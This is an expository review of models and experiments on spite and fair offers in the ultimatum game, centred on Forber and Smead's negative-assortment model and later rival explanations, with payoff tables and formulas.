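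Spite has no effect on the price when buyers compete for an item either. When nine buyers bid for an item worth $10 to each of them, the price rose to nearly $10 in all four countries. Spite changes a bargain when one person can block the deal, but here the seller can deal with someone else. A buyer who bids low out of spite therefore doesn't reduce the others' total gain, and he gives up his own chance of a profit. This is why Levine's model and Fehr and Schmidt's model both predict the same price as the selfish model, even though their players are far from selfish.

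### Anger, fairness and not wanting to know

Anger might lead people to refuse offers without weighing the consequences. This could still benefit them in the long run, because a person known to lose his temper gets better offers. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* (2012) concluded from modified ultimatum games with anonymous players that negative emotions can be enough to cause refusals. The low refusal rate in the 2023 impunity experiment counts against anger as the whole explanation, since an unfair offer can make someone angry even if he can't retaliate. But the two findings are compatible if angry people mainly want to hurt the person who angered them.

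*An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* (2024) notes that people refuse much less often when they believe a computer made the offer. This shows that they don't object simply to receiving a small amount. It is little help in identifying which social motive causes refusals, because a computer has no payoff to envy and no intentions to resent. A better test would use a computer that makes offers on behalf of a person who receives the money. Concern for relative payoff would still lead to refusals, while anger at someone's greed should not.

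Some researchers call refusing an unfair offer altruistic punishment, because they think it teaches the proposer to treat others better in future. If so, unusually altruistic people should refuse more often. Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues (2016), in *Is costly punishment altruistic?*, tested people who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory and found that they refused unfair offers no more often than a comparison group. People who described themselves as altruistic on a questionnaire did refuse more often, but the extraordinary altruists scored no higher on that questionnaire than the comparison group. The results suggest that responders have a social motive for refusing, but not necessarily a desire to help anyone.

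Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara cite several experiments, including one by Yamagishi and colleagues from 2012, that identified people who refuse offers because they want to be better off than the proposer. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that others who refuse the same offers divide money fairly when they have all the power. A single motive cannot easily explain both groups. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) explains them by combining two motives. The first is a dislike of having less than the other person. The second is the partly moral preference that Alger and Weibull described, in which a person gives some weight κ to what would happen if the other person acted as he does.

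In their model, nobody refuses a positive offer without some dislike of being behind. Morality alone never leads to a refusal, but it strengthens the effect of that dislike. A moral person gives less weight to the money he would get from this particular proposer and more to what he would get if everyone behaved like him. Provided he would not refuse his own offer, refusing someone else's costs him nothing in that imagined world. With linear payoffs, his smallest acceptable share becomes

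α / (1 − κ + 2α)

If α is 1/3, this rises from 0.20 when κ is 0 to 0.29 when κ is 0.5.

Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe used estimates from an earlier experiment to predict how different types of people would behave, and found two types that refuse positive offers. One gives nothing in the dictator game and the other gives a substantial share, much as Brañas-Garza and colleagues observed. The predicted minimum acceptable offers were well below those in real experiments, however, so the model describes the pattern better than the amounts. They use "spite" for any dislike of being behind, so their result that spite is necessary for refusal doesn't show that people who refuse want to get ahead.

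Kirchsteiger proposed a test that could separate envy from a concern for fairness. After accepting an offer, the responder would choose whether to give up some of his own gain to increase the proposer's. An envious responder would never give any up, so responders who gave up more after generous offers would be showing a concern for fairness.

*Deliberately Ignoring Inequality to Avoid Rejecting Unfair Offers*, from Springer Nature Research Communities, describes another experiment, in which responders could find out for free how unequal an offer was. Some looked and then refused, while others chose not to look and accepted. Someone who wanted to reduce the proposer's lead would look, because the answer tells him whether refusing is worth the money he would lose. Not looking makes sense for someone who would feel obliged to refuse an unfair offer but would rather have the money. It also makes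 sense for a selfish person, who would accept anyway and has no use for the information. Not looking is therefore only weak evidence of a concern for self-image.

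## How spite can make fair offers succeed in evolution

Responders who refuse unfair offers make even splits advantageous for proposers, but they also lose the share they were offered, and spiteful players died out in the mini-ultimatum game when players met at random. In Forber and Smead's model, spite survives when individuals meet other types more often than they would by chance, and fair offers usually become more common.

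The players in this model could be animals that compete for food, since they have no feelings about each other and form no expectations. The first to reach a patch defends either half of it or most of it, and the next to arrive either takes what is left or starts a fight that harms both.

### Four strategies and their payoffs

Besides the self-interested and spiteful strategies, which both demand the unfair share d, the mini-ultimatum game has two that offer an even split.

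| Strategy | Offer | Response to an unfair offer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Unfair | Accept |
| Spiteful | Unfair | Refuse |
| Tolerant | Even split | Accept |
| Strict | Even split | Refuse |

The next table gives the row player's total payoff from both roles, with values for d = 0.9 in brackets.

| | Against self-interested | Against spiteful | Against tolerant | Against strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
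| **Self-interested** | 1 | 1 − d (0.1) | d + 0.5 (1.4) | 0.5 |
| **Spiteful** | d (0.9) | 0 | d + 0.5 (1.4) | 0.5 |
| **Tolerant** | 1.5 − d (0.6) | 1.5 − d (0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| **Strict** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A spiteful player earns 0.1 less than a self-interested one against anybody who makes unfair offers, and the same against everybody else. The same is true of strict players compared with tolerant ones. So when all types face the same mix of partners, refusing unfair offers never raises a player's payoff and sometimes lowers it.

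Forber and Smead ran 10,000 simulations for each setting. Each run started from a random mixture of the four strategies and followed a step-by-step version of the replicator dynamics until each strategy's share stopped changing. With d = 0.9 and random meetings, 71.46 per cent of runs ended with everyone self-interested. The rest ended with only tolerant and strict players, so on average 28.5 per cent of offers were fair.

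A fair population needs enough strict players to keep self-interested ones out. A self-interested newcomer earns 1.4 from each tolerant player and 0.5 from each strict one, while the residents earn 1 from each other. The newcomer fails if more than 4/9 of the residents are strict. But strict players lose 0.1 each time they refuse, so their numbers fall relative to tolerant players as long as anyone makes unfair offers. Fair offers prevail only if the unfair proposers disappear before the strict players become too rare.

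The 71 per cent figure assumes that every starting mixture is equally likely. It describes what can happen in the model, not how often real populations end up unfair.

### When refusing an offer pays

To add negative assortment, Forber and Smead assume that with probability s, an individual meets a partner of a different type, drawn from the other types in proportion to how common they are. Otherwise it meets a random member of the population. With only two types, the assortment r defined earlier equals −s.

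Suppose a population contains only self-interested and spiteful players, and a share x is spiteful. Their average payoffs are

self-interested: (1 − s)(1 − xd) + s(1 − d)

spiteful: (1 − s)(1 − x)d + sd

Subtracting the first from the second leaves sd − (1 − d). The share x has dropped out, so spite gains ground at any frequency if

s > (1 − d) / d

This is the condition −r > c/h applied to a refusal, which costs the responder 1 − d and the proposer d. When d = 0.9, s must be above 1/9, and at s = 0.15 spiteful players earn 0.035 more than self-interested ones, whether they make up one in a thousand of the population or nearly all of it.

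If a responder refused an even split, each side would lose 0.5. Because the responder would lose as much as the proposer, s would have to be above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Forber and Smead conclude that fairness spreads because it is harder to spite. A proposer who offers half loses nothing when paired with a spiteful responder, while one who demands 0.9 loses the whole 0.9.

The table shows that moderately unfair offers are also hard to spite. Its last column assumes that negative assortment comes only from the population being small, so s = 1/(N − 1) in a population of N.

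| Proposer's demand | s must be above | Largest population in which spite can invade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 |

At s = 0.15, refusing is advantageous only when the proposer demands more than about 0.87. This creates pressure for an even split because the model allows only two offers. If proposers could choose any division, refusing would give no advantage against one who demanded 0.85. The responder would then get 0.15, which is more than 0.1 but far from half.

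### What the simulations found

The table shows the results for d = 0.9. The average payoffs in the spiteful and tolerant mixture follow from Forber and Smead's formulas, and the other figures come from their simulations.

| s | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending all self-interested | 71% | 71% | 59% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs ending tolerant and strict | 29% | 29% | 27% | 27% | 26% | 26% | 24% |
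| Runs ending spiteful and tolerant | 0 | 0 | 14% | 73% | 74% | 74% | 76% |
| Average payoff in the spiteful and tolerant mixture | – | – | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Fair offers, average of all runs | 28.5% | 29.2% | 34.5% | 60.6% | 55.7% | 50.7% | 43.7% |
| Fair offers with mutation | 0.1% | 0.1% | 6.0% | 46.6% | 41.0% | 34.4% | 26.8% |

Fair offers become more than twice as common between s = 0 and s = 0.15. Almost all of the increase comes from populations that would have ended up entirely self-interested but instead become a mixture of spiteful and tolerant players. Populations in which everyone is fair become slightly rarer.

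Beyond that point, more negative assortment means fewer fair offers. The self-interested outcome has already gone, so there is nothing left to gain by destabilising it, and the spiteful share of the mixture keeps rising. Forber and Smead's formula for that share simplifies to

(2d − 1)(1 + s) / (2(1 − s))

For d = 0.9, the formula puts the share of spiteful players at 54 per cent when s = 0.15 and 74 per cent when s = 0.30. At the value of s where spite can first invade a self-interested population, the share is one half for any d. So whenever negative assortment is strong enough to overturn self-interest, spiteful players are the majority in the mixture that replaces it.

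When s is between 1/14 and 1/9, the mixture and the self-interested population are both stable, and which one emerges depends on the starting point. This is why both appear at s = 0.10.

The improvement also depends on how unfair the unfair offer is. If the proposer demands 0.8 instead of 0.9, the mixture is stable only when s is above about 0.154, and spite can invade a self-interested population only when s is above 0.25. With this smaller demand, spite would not increase fairness at s = 0.15, the value that produced the most fair offers in the simulations.

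Mutation sharpens the contrast. In these runs, each new individual had a one in a thousand chance of getting a random strategy, which keeps a few unfair proposers in every population. Strict players lose a little payoff each time they reject an unfair offer, so tolerant players slowly replace them until self-interested players can take over. Without negative assortment, every run ended close to the all-self-interested population, with one offer in a thousand fair. At s = 0.15 or higher, every run ended near the spiteful and tolerant mixture.

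Forber and Smead conclude that in such cases only spite can maintain a substantial proportion of fair offers, provided all mutations are equally likely. If mutations from tolerant to strict players are common enough relative to others, a mostly strict population can last. Such a bias could exist where people learn their behaviour, for example if parents teach children to stand up for themselves.

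### Life in the mixed population

At s = 0.15, the mixture contains about 54 per cent spiteful and 46 per cent tolerant players. The two types earn the same average payoff in different ways.

| | Meetings with spiteful players | Meetings with tolerant players | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spiteful** | 46%, earning 0 | 54%, earning 1.4 | 0.756 |
| **Tolerant** | 61%, earning 0.6 | 39%, earning 1 | 0.756 |

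The payoffs have the same order as in the Hawk–Dove game. Spiteful players, like hawks, do very well against the other type and badly against their own. If spite became more common, spiteful players would meet each other more often and earn less, so their share of the population would fall back to its previous level.

Live Science's *Fairness May Have Roots in Spite, Study Finds* calls the tolerant players easy riders and describes them as the only type that can survive spite. Tolerant players make fair offers, which spiteful partners accept, and they accept the 0.1 that spiteful partners offer them. Strict players also make fair offers but reject the 0.1, so a rare strict newcomer would average only 0.73. The description fits the runs with mutation, but without mutation, about a quarter of runs ended with strict and tolerant players and no spiteful ones, even at s = 0.30.

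Self-interested players can't invade the mixture, even though they make the same offers as spiteful players and also accept 0.1 when someone offers it. A rare self-interested newcomer meets spiteful players 54 per cent of the time, whereas spiteful players meet each other only 46 per cent of the time. The newcomer averages 0.70, and its extra income as a responder doesn't make up for the extra refusals as a proposer.

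This fairness lowers the average payoff because spiteful players refuse about a quarter of all offers in the mixture. The average payoff there is 0.76, compared with 1 in any population where nobody refuses. Averaged over all runs, including those that end fairly, payoffs fall from 1 at s = 0 to 0.82 at s = 0.15 and 0.75 at s = 0.30.

Payoffs also become less equal within pairs. Two self-interested players take turns exploiting each other, and both finish with 1. When a spiteful player meets a tolerant one, they finish with 1.4 and 0.6. If individuals kept one role for life, payoffs in the self-interested population would be far less equal, with 0.9 for proposers and 0.1 for responders. How bad the unfair outcome is therefore depends on how often people switch roles, which a count of fair offers doesn't measure.

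### Why meeting one's own type does not help

Forber and Smead also simulated positive assortment, in which an individual meets its own type with a fixed probability and a random partner otherwise. Such assortment helps altruism spread, but it does not seem to have helped fairness in these simulations. As the probability rose from 0 to 0.30, the proportion of runs ending with only self-interested individuals went from 71.5 to 72.5 per cent.

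This is because, in the payoff table, two self-interested players earn 1 each when they meet, as do two tolerant or two strict players. Extra meetings with one's own type therefore give fair players no advantage over self-interested ones, and hurt only spiteful players.

In the Nash demand game, two players each demand a share of a resource at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the whole resource, each player gets what they demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Suppose the possible demands are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. Two players who demand 1/2 get half each, two who demand 1/3 get a third each and waste the rest, and two who demand 2/3 get nothing. Players who meet their own type more often therefore do best if they demand half.

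The philosopher Brian Skyrms used this game to explain how a norm of equal division could have evolved. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, largely reproduced his result in their own simulation. When players met at random, most starting populations ended up with everyone demanding half, but a substantial minority settled into an equal mixture of greedy and modest players. When players of every type were more likely than chance to meet their own type (a positive assortment of 0.2), almost every starting population ended at equal division.

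They then asked why every type should assort in the same way. Players who demand half gain by meeting each other, but modest players get a third from anybody, and greedy players do better by avoiding each other. When only those who demanded half sought each other out, the mixture of greedy and modest players reappeared. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the range of starting points that led to this mixture grew by about 67 per cent.

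Negative assortment thus hurts equal division in the demand game and helps it in the ultimatum game. When greedy players meet in the demand game, they ask for too much and get nothing, so they do better when they meet each other less often. Self-interested players in the ultimatum game accept each other's low offers, so fair offers need something else to lower these players' payoffs. Spiteful players do this by rejecting low offers.

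### How small the group has to be

Forber and Smead suggest that the negative assortment found in small populations may have mattered for early humans, who seem to have lived in relatively small groups.

The numbers make this hard to accept as the main cause. With s = 1/(N − 1), the condition for spite to invade becomes

N < 1 / (1 − d)

For d = 0.9, spite can invade only if the group size N is below ten, as in the earlier example. In a group of 30, spite could invade only if proposers demanded more than 96.7 per cent, and in a group of 100, more than 99 per cent. An existing mixture of spiteful and tolerant players is somewhat easier to maintain. For d = 0.9, it resists self-interested newcomers when s is above 1/14, which means the group has fewer than 15 members.

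These limits favour the argument because they assume that a group's members compete only with each other, which is when harming a neighbour is most advantageous. Chance also strongly influences which strategies survive in groups this small, whereas Forber and Smead's equations describe a population so large that chance has no effect.

In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) had already linked small groups to fair offers using indirect evolution, in which preferences spread instead of strategies. In their model, a preference for punishing unfair offers succeeds when players interact in small groups, even anonymously, and proposers then almost always split the resource equally. This agreement strengthens the case that small numbers can favour refusals, but the result still depends on small groups.

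Forber and Smead also mention hostility between groups. People can tell insiders from outsiders, and encounters with outsiders may involve strong negative assortment. This would produce negative assortment overall only if strategies differed between groups and people played most of their ultimatum games with outsiders. If they divided food and tools mainly within their own group, the same differences would make them meet their own type more often.

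### Who meets whom

Larger populations need some other source of negative assortment, and in them the rule gives inconsistent counts of meetings. Suppose 10 of 1,000 individuals are spiteful, the rest are self-interested, and s is 0.15. Each self-interested player then has a spiteful partner about 16 per cent of the time. If everyone has one meeting, the rule gives the 990 self-interested players about 157 meetings with spiteful players, but gives the 10 spiteful players only about 10 meetings with self-interested ones, even though the two totals should count the same meetings.

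The two counts agree only when the types are equally common. If self-interested players make up a share y and spiteful players a share x, the rule gives

y × (s + (1 − s)x) meetings on one side

x × (s + (1 − s)y) on the other

The two counts are equal only if sy = sx. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, call encounters balanced when the counts match. They show that no balanced rule can keep negative assortment constant at every mixture of types in an infinitely large population, because a very rare type can't make up a fixed share of everyone else's meetings.

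Balanced encounters would make it much harder for spite to get started. The best case for spite is that spiteful players never meet each other. A self-interested player then has a spiteful partner x/(1 − x) of the time, and this has to exceed (1 − d)/d. The condition simplifies to

x > 1 − d

For d = 0.9, spite can grow only once it makes up more than a tenth of the population. This threshold also limits group size, because a single mutant makes up more than a tenth of a population only if there are fewer than ten members. In a large population, spite could reach that level only through chance or frequent mutation.

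This objection applies less strongly to the mixture of spiteful and tolerant players. Among 1,000 individuals at s = 0.15, there are about 292 meetings between the two types when counted from the spiteful players' side and about 280 when counted from the tolerant players' side. The mismatch is small because the types are almost equally common. So the mixture could plausibly last if it arose, but the simulations overstate how many starting points lead to it.

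The rule also makes payoffs jump when a new type appears. In a population where everyone is self-interested, nobody can meet a different type, and Forber and Smead assume that individuals earn nothing from the share of meetings set aside for other types. At s = 0.15, everyone therefore earns 0.85. If one spiteful mutant appears among a million residents, it takes up 15 per cent of everyone's meetings and the residents earn 0.865. If the mutant is tolerant, they earn 1.06. Forber and Smead acknowledge the jump and give it as one reason for adding mutation, which ensures that no type is ever completely absent. But even with mutation, an extremely rare type can still take up 15 per cent of everyone's meetings.

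Unbalanced encounters are sometimes realistic. As Izquierdo and colleagues explain, individuals may meet partners at different rates, with success depending on the average payoff per meeting. Or perhaps only the meetings a player starts affect his payoff. Ten spiteful individuals could then take part in 157 meetings started by others without any effect on their own payoffs.

Izquierdo and colleagues build on this idea with a model in which each player looks at k possible partners and, under negative assortment, picks one of a different type if there is one. When a type is very rare, hardly anyone finds it, so the rule does not change the stability of uniform populations in games with two strategies. For self-interested and spiteful players with d = 0.9 and k = 2, their formula implies that spite can spread only once spiteful players exceed about 6 per cent of the population. With k = 10,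 the threshold is just over 1 per cent.

In that model, though, self-interested players choose spiteful partners, who give them 0.1, over their own type, who would give them 1. D'Arms and colleagues' question about the demand game applies here too. Of the four types, only spiteful players do badly with their own kind, so only they have a clear reason to avoid each other.

Suppose that spiteful players avoid each other with probability s and self-interested players meet partners at random. The difference between their payoffs becomes sdx − (1 − d), which now depends on how common spite is. At s = 0.15, spite spreads only if it makes up more than 74 per cent of the population. Under Forber and Smead's rule, spite could spread even when it was very rare, because self-interested players kept meeting the few spiteful ones.

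Forber and Smead acknowledge that applying the same s to every type is a simplification, and that some types may be better than others at finding or avoiding particular partners. They leave open what would happen if assortment and spite evolved together. Some later models change other parts of the setting. For example, *Stochastic ultimatum game* (2026) lets the resource environment evolve.

### Whether these refusals are punishment

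Both strict and spiteful players refuse unfair offers, but Forber and Smead count only the strict players' refusals as punishment, which they define as harm aimed at someone who has broken an expectation about how to behave. In a population of tolerant and strict players, everyone offers half, so players can expect an even split. Refusals occur only when an unfair proposer appears, and the possibility of refusal gives newcomers a reason to be fair.

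In the mixture of spiteful and tolerant players, more than half of all offers are unfair, so an unfair offer doesn't violate an expectation of fairness. Refusals are common, and the players who refuse unfair offers also make them. Refusing survives because it disproportionately harms other types. Self-interested newcomers make the same offers as spiteful players but are refused more often because they meet spiteful players more often.

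The refusals still affect which offers earn more. At s = 0.15, a newcomer who meets members of the mixture at random earns 0.41 on average by demanding 0.9 and 0.50 by offering an even split. The UCLA Institute for Society and Genetics' *Fairness 'can evolve through spite'* quotes Forber as saying that we are fair because we fear that others are spiteful, and that fairness is the best defence. A newcomer here would have the same reason to offer half as one facing strict players. The distinction is therefore more about why refusing persists and whether it enforces a norm than about how it affects a proposer's earnings.

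The two kinds of refuser resemble the fair and spiteful groups that Brañas-Garza and colleagues found in the laboratory, but those groups were in the same population. In Forber and Smead's model, strict and spiteful players never last together, because tolerant players outcompete the strict ones as long as spiteful players keep making unfair offers.

Forber and Smead suggest that spite could still have been a starting point for punishment. A habit of refusing offers might first have spread through negative assortment. Later, once people met repeatedly and remembered who had refused what, a spiteful player's reputation might have encouraged others to offer him more. Forber and Smead's model can't test this because its players meet only once and remember nothing.

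## Whether fair offers need spite: later models and rival explanations

Later models extend Forber and Smead's by letting players make other offers, treat some partners better than others, or meet repeatedly. Other researchers explain fair offers without spite. In several of their accounts, refusing an offer benefits the person who refuses.

### Adding over-generous offers

In *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness*, Zhang and Fu (2017) added three strategies to the four in Forber and Smead's model. One offers slightly more than half and accepts anything. The other two refuse every unequal offer, even one that favours them. Of these two, one offers almost nothing and the other offers half. Some experiments have found people, mostly outside student populations, who refuse over-generous offers.

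Zhang and Fu studied finite populations under weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. All strategies then stay about equally common, and small differences in payoff determine which is slightly more common. They began with self-interested and strict players and added the other types one at a time. The table gives payoffs from both roles when the low offer is close to zero.

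| Type of partner, in order of entry | Self-interested player earns | Strict player earns | Who is ahead after this type enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Strict | 0.5 | 1 | Neither |
| Tolerant | 1.5 | 1 | Self-interested |
| Spiteful | 0 | 0.5 | Neither |
| Over-generous, accepts anything | 1.5 | 1 | Self-interested |
| Offers little, refuses unequal offers | 0 | 0.5 | Neither |
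| Offers half, refuses unequal offers | 0.5 | 1 | Strict |

Self-interested players gain an advantage by exploiting tolerant ones. Spiteful players cancel this advantage exactly, because they refuse low offers and accept even ones. Zhang and Fu conclude that spite promotes fairness and altruism inhibits it. But they class tolerant players, who offer an even split, as altruists. Their result concerns whether strict players outnumber self-interested ones, not how many offers are fair.

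They credit the last step to the refusal of over-generous offers. A simpler reason, which the table suggests, is that strict players gain a partner who offers them half and accepts half from them. A second copy of the strict strategy would have had the same effect, and refusing a generous offer only costs the newcomer money. When selection is too weak to remove any strategy, the ranking depends heavily on which strategies the modeller includes.

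Fair strategies came first in populations of 20, 80 and 660. Larger populations had relatively more altruism and less spite, which fits Schaffer's argument that harming others is most advantageous when there are few of them.

### Spite from prejudice

In *Prejudice driven spite*, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025) let players meet at random but treat some partners better than others. Each player has one of Forber and Smead's four strategies and is either prejudiced or unprejudiced, giving eight types. Proposers offer either 0.1 or 0.5, and responders have a minimum acceptable offer of either 0.1 or 0.5.

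A prejudiced player adjusts these amounts by e, the strength of the prejudice. With other prejudiced players, he adds e to a low offer and subtracts e from a high minimum. With unprejudiced players, he subtracts e from a high offer and adds e to a low minimum.

The researchers simulated populations of 10, 20 and 100 with occasional mutation. In the largest population under strong selection, almost everyone became prejudiced. Spiteful players were nearly absent when e was 0.15 but made up about half the population when it was 0.25, with the jump at 0.2.

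The threshold is the point at which two prejudiced spiteful players start to accept each other's offers. Each offers 0.1 + e and demands at least 0.5 − e. At e = 0.15 they reject each other's offers, because 0.25 is below the minimum of 0.35, but at e = 0.25 they offer 0.35 and accept anything from 0.25 up. Spiteful players got nothing from each other in Forber and Smead's model, and enough prejudice removes that disadvantage.

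Below the threshold, most players in large populations were self-interested. Above it, self-interested and spiteful players were about equally common, and the other types became rarer as the population grew. Fairness did not increase above the threshold. Rare mutants could not displace the prejudiced version of the strict strategy below the threshold, but they could above it.

The jump also exaggerates how much harm players do. Above the threshold, the model's rules make prejudiced spiteful players and prejudiced self-interested players behave identically. At e = 0.25, both types offer 0.35 to prejudiced partners and accept 0.35 from them. Both offer 0.1 to unprejudiced partners but refuse 0.1 from them. Neither type has a selective advantage over the other, which explains why each makes up about half the population. Refusals are rare because hardly any unprejudiced players are left.

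When Patra and colleagues made players hostile to the other type without favouring their own, the jump disappeared. This supports the explanation above, because only favouritism lets spiteful players deal with each other.

### Refusals that let a resource recover

Refusing an offer may also preserve what the players are bargaining over. In *Stochastic ultimatum game*, Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty (2026) modelled owners of a renewable resource who repeatedly offer a partner either half or 5 per cent of the harvest. The players harvest the resource, running it down, only if the partner accepts. Each player's move depends on the state of the resource and on the other's last move.

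The simulations began with a depleted resource and owners and partners who always settled for unfair deals. They ran for 100,000 generations with 10 to 100 owners and an equal number of partners. When the resource grew quickly, it recovered whatever the players did, and most deals became fair. When it grew slowly, it recovered only after a refusal, and partners often refused low offers while it was depleted. One common outcome was a cycle in which a refusal restored the resource, the players shared the next harvest equally, and the resource ran down again.

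Suppose a full resource yields 1 and a depleted one yields 0.2. If the players make an unfair deal in two successive rounds, the owner gets 0.38 in total and the partner 0.02. If the partner refuses in the first round and they split a full harvest equally in the second, each gets 0.5. Both gain from the refusal, so it counts as mutual benefit under West and colleagues' lifetime accounting. *Stochastic ultimatum game* calls it spite because both players get nothing in the round when the partner refuses.

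The refusals also did not make fairness more common overall. With a slow-growing resource and large populations, fairness was lowest at the intermediate game lengths where spite was highest. Fair deals were more reliably common when the resource grew fast and players had little reason to refuse.

In *Spite, egotism, population stability, and resource conservation*, Vickery and Brown (2009) had found a similar benefit in a predator-prey model. Spiteful predators spend effort on harming each other and eat less, so more prey survive. This can stabilise both populations and even increase the number of predators. Altruism can have the opposite effect.

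In the predator model, however, every predator can hunt the surviving prey, so conserving prey gives spiteful individuals no special advantage, and spite must first be able to spread for some other reason. In the ultimatum model, by contrast, the player who refuses an offer shares the next harvest. Vickery and Brown's predators also don't bargain, so their model doesn't address fairness, but like Forber and Smead's, it predicts a stable mixture of spiteful and non-spiteful individuals.

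### Playing the same partner again

Repeated play can make refusals worthwhile even if the resource never changes. In *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026) had proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.05 to the same responder over several rounds. Responders set their minimum acceptable offer at the same time as proposers made their offer, and each player reacted only to the partner's previous move.

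A compliant player starts by offering or demanding half, and then copies the partner's last move. If a compliant responder meets a proposer who always offers 0.05, he refuses in the first round and gives in afterwards. The proposer gets nothing at first and 0.95 in each later round. If δ is the chance of another round, this averages 0.95δ per round, compared with 0.5 for a compliant proposer. Compliance therefore discourages unfair offers only when

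δ < 0.5 / 0.95

This is about 0.53, or an average of roughly two rounds. In longer games, the proposer has time to recover what he lost in the first round.

A tough responder, who demands half in every round, never lets him recover it. Compliant proposers and tough responders can therefore keep out pairs who always settle for unfair deals, however long the game is. But compliant responders earn as much as tough ones while every offer is fair, so they can become common by chance, and unfair proposers can then exploit them. Forber and Smead's strict players have the same weakness.

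The long-run simulations produced less fairness in longer games and in larger populations. With 50 proposers and 50 responders, compliant pairs were common when δ was 0.3 but almost disappeared when it was 0.9. This effect of game length is the opposite of the usual result for cooperation, which lasts better when partners expect many more rounds. The result assumes that compliant responders begin by demanding half, since otherwise an unfair proposer would lose nothing in the first round.

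Repetition also gives responders a reason to demand more. A responder who demands little from a compliant proposer gets 0.05 in the next round instead of 0.5, whereas in Forber and Smead's model a responder never loses by demanding little.

### A reputation for refusing

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) applied this idea to strangers. According to *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018), they found that fairness evolves if proposers can find out how responders reacted to past offers. Proposers then make low offers to responders known to accept them.

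The mini-ultimatum game shows how much information this requires. Suppose proposers offer half if they know that the responder would refuse a low offer, and otherwise demand 0.9. A responder who refuses low offers gains 0.4 when the proposer knows this and loses 0.1 when the proposer doesn't, so he comes out ahead on average if proposers know more than one time in five. This is true even if he meets many people, doesn't avoid his own type and doesn't care about the proposer's payoff.

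Information alone doesn't explain why offers stop at half. If proposers could learn every responder's minimum and always met it, a responder would do better to demand 0.8 than half. This problem can't arise when only two offers are possible. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) note in *Evolution and the ultimatum game* that the original model also restricted which strategies players could use, and they built a version that lifts some of these restrictions.

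### Refusal as a cheap mistake

Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) proposed that refusals of low offers persist because responders lose little by refusing. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate this with €10 to divide. A responder who refuses €1 loses only that €1, but the proposer loses the €8 that an acceptable offer of €2 would have left. Learning or selection therefore acts faster on proposers than on responders. If mutation or experiment keeps introducing responders who refuse low offers, they can last long enough to make such offers risky. According to *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), populations in such models can evolve to make high offers and refuse low ones.

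In a model by Rand, Tarnita, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2013), chance produced fair offers in a population of 100. Each individual had an offer and a minimum acceptable offer, both between 0 and 1. Selection pushed both numbers down, but mutants received random values from the whole range, which average 0.5. The weaker the selection, the closer the population's averages came to 0.5.

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that both results come mainly from this bias in the mutations. When most offers and minimums in the population are near zero, a random mutant almost always offers and demands more than the individual it replaces. They reran the 2013 model with mutants that differed from their parents by at most 0.1 in either direction. Average offers and minimums were lower, and they reached the levels found in experiments only under weaker selection.

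Even then, very weak selection led to an average of 0.5, because that is the middle of the range. A modeller can get any average between 0 and 0.5 by choosing how weak selection is, so matching the average offer in experiments is poor evidence for this explanation.

A better test is to look at how responders' minimum acceptable offers vary. If refusing never brings an advantage, most responders should accept almost any offer, and higher minimums should become steadily rarer. Akdeniz and van Veelen report that experiments don't show this pattern, so they reject both models and the idea that people in experiments are selfish but make mistakes. The test favours explanations in which people can gain by refusing.

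Responders in laboratory experiments also became less willing to accept low offers over time. This suggests that their refusals were not mistakes, since people should make fewer mistakes with practice. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* cites this finding from a 2011 analysis by Cooper and Dutcher, which combined experiments in which people played repeatedly with changing partners.

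### Neighbours and new partners

Fair offers can also spread when individuals play with and copy their neighbours. *Accuracy in strategy imitations promotes the evolution of fairness* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2012) models players on a square grid, where each played both roles with four neighbours and tended to copy those who earned more. Players who demanded more than they offered, as spiteful players do, soon died out, because neighbours who copy each other become alike and such players refuse each other's offers.

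The survivors demanded roughly what they offered, and fairer players can then take over. Suppose two neighbours each refuse any offer lower than their own, and one offers 0.4 while the other offers 0.3. The second accepts the first's offer but the first rejects the second's, so the first earns 0.6 and the second 0.4. Each would earn 1 with a neighbour of its own type, so the difference at the border between types favours the fairer player. The same argument applies to every offer up to half.

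The fairer player wins here by refusing. If it accepted 0.3, it would earn 0.9, but its neighbour would earn 1.1 and gain the advantage. Refusing lowers both players' payoffs in that meeting, but it succeeds because the neighbour is also a competitor, as in Gardner and West's theory of spite. So fairness still spreads through costly harm, even though the strategy that Forber and Smead call spiteful dies out on the grid.

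In Szolnoki and colleagues' model, offers depended heavily on how many offer levels were allowed. With only three or five levels, the two lowest-demanding strategies survived together and offers stayed low. The usual winner offered about 0.32 with 11 levels, about 0.45 with 41, and about 0.48 with 161. Reducing the game to two offers therefore makes it harder for fairness to spread on the grid, whereas in Forber and Smead's model it allows spite to raise offers to half.

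Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015), in *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, found that local interaction made little difference when selection was weak, because fair strategies did well without it. Local interaction helped fairness more as selection grew stronger, which suggests that it can promote fairness in a way that random drift cannot.

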